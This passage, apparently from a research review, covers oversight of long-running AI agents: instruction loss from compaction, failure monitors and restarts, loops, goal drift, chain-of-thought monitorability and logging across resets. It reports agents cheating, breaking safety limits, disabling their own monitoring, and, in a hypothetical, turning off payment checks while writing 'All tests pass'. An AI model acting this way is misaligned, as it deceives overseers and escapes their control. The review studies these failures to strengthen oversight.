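In wider tests with instructions inserted into long transcripts, summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. That figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because most of the summarisers were small open models and some transcripts were unrelated conversations joined together. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how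 to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

After restarting with a clean context, an agent can tell from a half-built feature what the user wanted, but not that the user said to leave the payment system alone, because that instruction isn't in the code.

The losses also accumulate because each summary builds on the one before. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. If every summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first, about 3% would have survived to the tenth, but 36% did, presumably because some models keep rules much better than others. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The lost rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, which began before the first compaction.

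Storing instructions separately from the summary works better than asking the summariser to preserve them. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used already asked for lasting constraints. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) told models, including Claude Opus 4.7, to keep every safety rule word for word, and rules still disappeared with every model family tested. Wang and colleagues had a model extract the user's constraints into a separate list, which the software attached after each compaction, and over 90% survived. A harness that resets the context can do the same by loading the user's original instructions into every new session. For actions such as deleting emails, it is safer still to have the software require approval, because that safeguard doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

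### Which benefits are likely to last

Only some models needed resets to keep them from winding down their work early. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" once Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem. Training may remove other reasons for resets. In *No Reset* (2026), training agents on sequences of unrelated tasks in one session narrowed the gap between their performance with an accumulated history and with a clean start. Developers should therefore retest whether resets help whenever the model changes.

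The advantage of a fresh look at stalled work has not disappeared in the same way. The clearest example came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the newer of the two models Lyu and colleagues tested. However, the evidence for this advantage comes from one task, and no comparable test covers Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. For now, the evidence supports clearing the context when an agent stops making progress, but not on a fixed schedule.

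Keeping the task list, test results and user instructions in files should remain useful with any model, because every context has a limit and a summary can leave things out without anyone noticing. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues for handing work over through files because errors build up when each session inherits only a summary of the last. The files themselves need checking, preferably by tests or an evaluator that did not write them. Shorter contexts will stay cheaper as long as developers charge for the text a model rereads, but the saving is worthwhile only if the agent doesn't need the removed text.

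## How should long agent runs be monitored?

Software that restarts stalled agents must first detect the stall. Few people will watch a run for hours, so developers usually leave this to a monitor, which may be a simple program or a second model. A monitor may also have to detect harmful or unauthorised actions, which can occur even when the agent is completing its task well. This section covers failing runs first because the evidence on them is much better.

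### Predicting failure from the first few tokens

Some researchers have reported that a model's internal state can be used to predict very early whether an attempt will succeed, in one case after only four tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* tests that claim using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

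Bulut rebuilt a published predictor that uses a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Bulut used 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems by a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. When pairs of attempts were drawn from all the problems, the predictor scored 0.849 after four tokens, about the same as the published result. When both attempts in a pair were at the same problem, it scored 0.496, no better than chance. The same-problem comparison used the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, and the score stayed at chance at all ten points Bulut checked, up to 512 tokens.

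The predictor had learned how hard each problem was. Bulut also rated each attempt using only how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, and this rating scored 0.981.

The hidden states did contain a little information about individual attempts. A predictor trained to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the information came from three problems on which failures were rare. On two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. These results cover only one small model and only mathematics, so they don't rule out useful early signals elsewhere.

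### Why difficulty can't justify a restart

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two real bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times, and succeeded nine times on the easy bug and once on the hard one. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the attempts themselves and gives every attempt at the easy bug a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the hard bug a 90% risk. It scores 0.90 across all 20 attempts but 0.5 on each bug separately.

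The overall score combines two kinds of pairs:

$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{same task}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different tasks}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs in which both attempts were at the same task. Here $w$ is 0.18. In the large collections of runs that researchers normally use, it is below 0.001, so the overall score reveals almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

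Software that trusted this predictor would restart every attempt at the hard bug, but each new attempt would have the same 10% chance as before. More generally, suppose a fresh attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$. A monitor stops a share $r$ of the attempts that would fail and a share $f$ of those that would succeed, and the software gives each stopped attempt one full restart. The chance of success then changes by

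$$(1-p)\,r\,p - p\,f\,(1-p) = p(1-p)(r-f).$$

If $p$ is 60%, $r$ is 50% and $f$ is 10%, restarts raise the success rate by 9.6 percentage points. If the monitor can't distinguish successful from failing attempts at the same task, $r$ equals $f$ and restarts use more compute without raising the success rate. Only a same-task comparison can justify a restart, because all three numbers have to describe the same task.

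### Do published failure detectors pass the test?

The detectors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested did not do so early in a run. The researchers used collections of runs in which the same agent had attempted the same task several times, mostly in software engineering. They rebuilt Automata, a detector by Cho and colleagues (2026), and ran the released versions of Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval and Dubey's (2026) monitor.

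| Detector | Point in the run | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automata | After one turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval | Before the agent acts | Up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval | End of the run | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |
| Dubey's monitor | Late in the run | 0.58–0.60 | 0.55–0.57 |

Some published scores also benefit from leaked information about the run's length. Researchers often test a detector at a set fraction of the run, such as a quarter, but nobody can locate that point until the run has ended. Automata scored 0.63 at the quarter mark and 0.57 at a fixed turn, when it had seen about as much of the run.

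Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed from the Start* that hidden states predict an agent's failure from its first round of interaction, and use this to abandon runs early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar predictors on two open models and got average same-task scores of 0.509 and 0.513. They did not test Ruan's detector, which may do better, but its published accuracy could come from recognising hard tasks.

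For agents built on Llama 3 models, the evidence improves as a run goes on, with the same-task score rising from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed at chance through twenty turns. In a comparison of 17 models, the weakest model's failures were fairly predictable (0.832), while the two strongest models scored 0.444 and 0.490. These results suggest that the detectors may not work well on the best current agents.

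Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also calculated how good a detector would have to be for early stopping to help. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and gave the tokens saved by stopping one run to other runs. Stopping runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only when the detector's same-task score reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The threshold would differ for someone with a single task to finish.

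Knowing which tasks are hard was much more useful for deciding what to attempt. With two million tokens, software that chose tasks by another model's success rates and each task's average token use solved about 167, compared with 53 for software that took them in turn. A real system would probably gain less, because the averages came from the same recorded runs used in the comparison. Still, this fits the earlier result that someone with thousands of problems should move on after a failure.

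### Restarting the runs a monitor flags

A more direct test is to restart the flagged runs and count the outcomes. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to read the task description and an agent's last eight steps. The training data included pairs of good and bad runs at the same task, and how many of the required tests each unfinished repair would pass. The model raised no alarms in the first 20 steps.

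At its most sensitive setting, the monitor flagged 194 of 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. The complete recordings showed that 114 of these would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. These counts correspond to the paper's percentages.

| After the alarm | Failures rescued, of 114 | Successes lost, of 80 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with nothing kept | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Restart with the old code edits on offer | 33 | 7 | 26 |

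The model solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts. Of the 114 restarts, 23 succeeded, but about 76 would have if the flagged failures had been on tasks of average difficulty. Most of the alarms were probably on tasks the model would have failed again. A version of the monitor without access to the recent steps still caught 56% of the failures at this setting, compared with 68% for the full version.

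Offering the old edits to the restarted run made restarts worthwhile, largely because a false alarm no longer destroyed good work. But these restarts used 44% more tokens overall than letting every run finish, while restarts from scratch used 18% more.

A monitor can save money without passing the same-task test if its only job is to decide when to give up. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small models to score the last three steps of a coding run and stop it when failure looked likely. They tested this on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one run per task for each model, so the data can't show whether the monitor recognises bad runs or hard tasks. Stopping lowers the cost per solved task if

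$$g > m + r_s,$$

where $g$ is the share of running costs saved, $m$ is the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and $r_s$ is the share of successful runs stopped by mistake.

On one set of coding tasks, the monitor lowered Luna's cost per solved task by 24%, but it stopped about 40 runs that would have succeeded and 30 that would have failed. That tradeoff might suit someone with a large backlog of optional tasks, but not someone who needs every task done. Large models were expensive to use as monitors. On another set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the runs it was checking.

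### Loops and stalls

Repeated actions are firmer evidence than a predicted outcome, because software can read them directly from the record. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an exact repeat of an earlier tool call that returns exactly the same result. On tasks that needed many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history, and in 57.3% when the software summarised the history every time it passed 4,096 tokens.

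An agent is more likely to repeat an action if it loses the record of it. Chen and colleagues took 300 of these shortened histories and removed the latest tool call and its result. The model then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. But summaries that listed past calls did little to reduce looping over whole runs.

Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of other runs. The two groups again include different tasks, and hard tasks may cause both loops and failures. More than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs succeeded, so one repeated call is a poor reason to discard a run.

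Stopping an agent from looping doesn't necessarily make its run succeed either. When software refused to execute duplicate calls, Qwen3-8B's success rate hardly changed (25.3% against 25.1%). Training the model not to loop cut its average run from 15 steps to fewer than 5, but raised its success rate only to 25.9%. For this model, loops mostly wasted steps in runs that would have failed anyway. The same training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

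Some harnesses respond to loops gently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one that waits for three identical calls in a row and then asks the user what to do. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends the agent a reminder after five.

Exact matching misses an agent that keeps making slightly different edits and failing the same test. The checker in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) therefore also looks for recurring errors and for repeated reading without any edits. It uses fixed rules and no model, so it takes almost no compute to run. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) calls a model only after a rule raises an alarm. The model is given recent actions and error messages, and is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as a change in which failures occur.

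*DUPLEX* (2026) goes further and can undo work. Every five steps, a model reviews the last fifteen, and the software can restore an earlier version of the code from git. It considers this only when the agent repeats errors in a strict loop, departs from the task for a sustained period, or leaves damaged source files unrepaired. It seems sensible to respond to a few repeats with a reminder, and to roll back only when both the tests and the record show that the work has stopped progressing.

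It is hard to know how far to roll back a failed run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted two open models from many points in failed coding runs and measured how often each restart succeeded. They also had four leading models mark the first mistake in each run. Judges from different model families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases, and two of the judges found mistakes in nearly all the successful runs they read. Restarting from the best measured point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting from a judge's chosen step lowered it by 3 to 8 points. Finding the best point took many restarts, so it is impractical during a live run. The last saved version that passed its tests is probably a better default than a model's opinion of where the run went wrong.

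Every agent also needs a hard limit on steps or spending in case these checks fail. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit across 47 projects. Watching how full the context is isn't enough either. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered, and the collapses weren't clearly connected to the context filling up.

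### Do agents keep to their goals?

An agent can also work steadily on the wrong thing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. Their agent managed a share portfolio with a goal such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles pressed it to cut carbon emissions instead. All four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted to some extent. They drifted much less when explicitly instructed to pursue only the assigned goal.

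*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which held to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking usually continued the drift.

A model's own history could have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its standing instructions to minimising emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit with thinking off but switched with thinking on. There were only ten runs per condition, but the results suggest that a clean context could help an agent return to its instructions. But a reset would not undo the agent's earlier purchases. In a related test, models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini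 had built for an earlier goal. Some invested new money according to the current goal but failed to sell the old shares.

Current agents seem to keep to their goals well in ordinary work. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games in runs of around a thousand model calls with several compactions, and between 96% and 100% of their operations served the task. On large games, GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its original plan in nearly 9% of its operations in the last quarter of a run, but all of its work still served the goal. Most such departures came from work approved after the agent wrote its plan, so a monitor that compared actions with that plan would raise many false alarms.

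An agent can keep pursuing its goal while breaking the limits set for it. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes agents that return to an earlier task and no longer follow a safety limit set for it. The failure rate reached 11.5% for GPT-5.5. The failures observed with that model stopped when the relevant limits were restored and software checked each action before it ran. The same combination should help when compaction drops a user's instructions.

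### Is longer reasoning easier to monitor?

A monitor can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, which might reveal a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether a person can follow that reasoning (legibility) from whether it reflects how the model reached its decision (faithfulness). Legible reasoning can still omit the real reason for a decision.

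Longer chains of thought aren't necessarily more faithful or easier to monitor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested models trained to reason more briefly. Faithfulness mostly fell, but the chains remained largely as useful for detecting unwanted behaviour. Some models that wrote longer chains than others were still much harder to monitor. Monitors built on language models also miss more harmful actions when transcripts are very long.

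According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence on how readable their models' reasoning is, but they define readability differently, so their reports aren't yet comparable. Outsiders often can't check readability themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A company that monitors agents built on these models may have to rely mostly on the agents' actions.

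### What a reset does to the record

Resets should make long agent runs easier to oversee. They divide a run into sessions short enough for a monitor to read in full. They also produce handoff notes, which give a person the agent's account of what it has done in a form that takes a minute to read.

But splitting the record can hide behavior that spans several sessions. Suppose the agent building the booking website turns off payment checks in one session so that its tests run faster, and writes "All tests pass" in the notes. In the next session, it reads the notes and publishes the site. Turning off a check during testing is ordinary, and so is publishing a site whose tests pass. Only someone who compares the two sessions will see that the site went live without payment checks.

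No monitor can solve this problem by reading one session more carefully. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) makes a related point about properties defined by a difference between two runs, such as whether a model behaves differently when it believes someone is watching. In Xu's tests, monitors that had to imagine the second run did no better than chance, but they did well when given a real second run and a rule for comparing the two.

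Like compaction, a reset can also lose the agent's reasons for its choices and the limits the user set. A reviewer who reads only the notes may then be unable to tell whether a choice was sound. The agent may also break a rule it no longer has, without showing any sign of intent.

### Practices for runs with resets and restarts

None of these studies tested a complete monitoring system for agents that reset, so the following practices are inferences from separate results.

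The software should keep a full log of the run, including every tool call and its result, each version of the notes, and the reasoning where the developer provides it. This log should be stored outside the agent's context, so that the agent can work with a short history while the monitor searches across sessions. The agent should not be able to edit the log or switch off the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened safety monitoring while doing other tasks. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

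The safeguards against lost instructions also apply here. The software should reload the user's original limits at each reset and require approval for the riskiest actions.

A separate reviewer should compare each handoff note with the log. If the agent writes that the tests pass, the log should contain a passing test run from after the last edit. The reviewer should also look for actions missing from the note, especially changes to permissions, security settings and tests. In the booking example, this review would have found the missing payment checks before the site was published.

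Finally, the software should log every restart with the reason for it, and keep the abandoned attempt. This matters most when the reason is a suspected violation. Suppose 90% of an agent's attempts at a task break a rule, because the rule makes the task much harder, and the monitor catches 90% of violations with no false alarms. If the software keeps restarting until an attempt passes, 9% of all attempts will be violations that pass and 10% will follow the rule, so the accepted attempt will break the rule 47% of the time. Someone who sees only that attempt has no reason to suspect a violation, but a log showing four restarts for the same violation is a strong reason to examine the attempt closely.

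For restarts caused by stalls, developers can also use the log to check how well the monitor works. If the software restarts every flagged run, they can't learn how many would have succeeded. Letting a random share of flagged runs continue, within a spending limit and only when there is no suspicion of harm, would show how often the alarms are wrong. Developers could then compare continued and restarted runs of the same task, which most published evaluations of detectors don't do.
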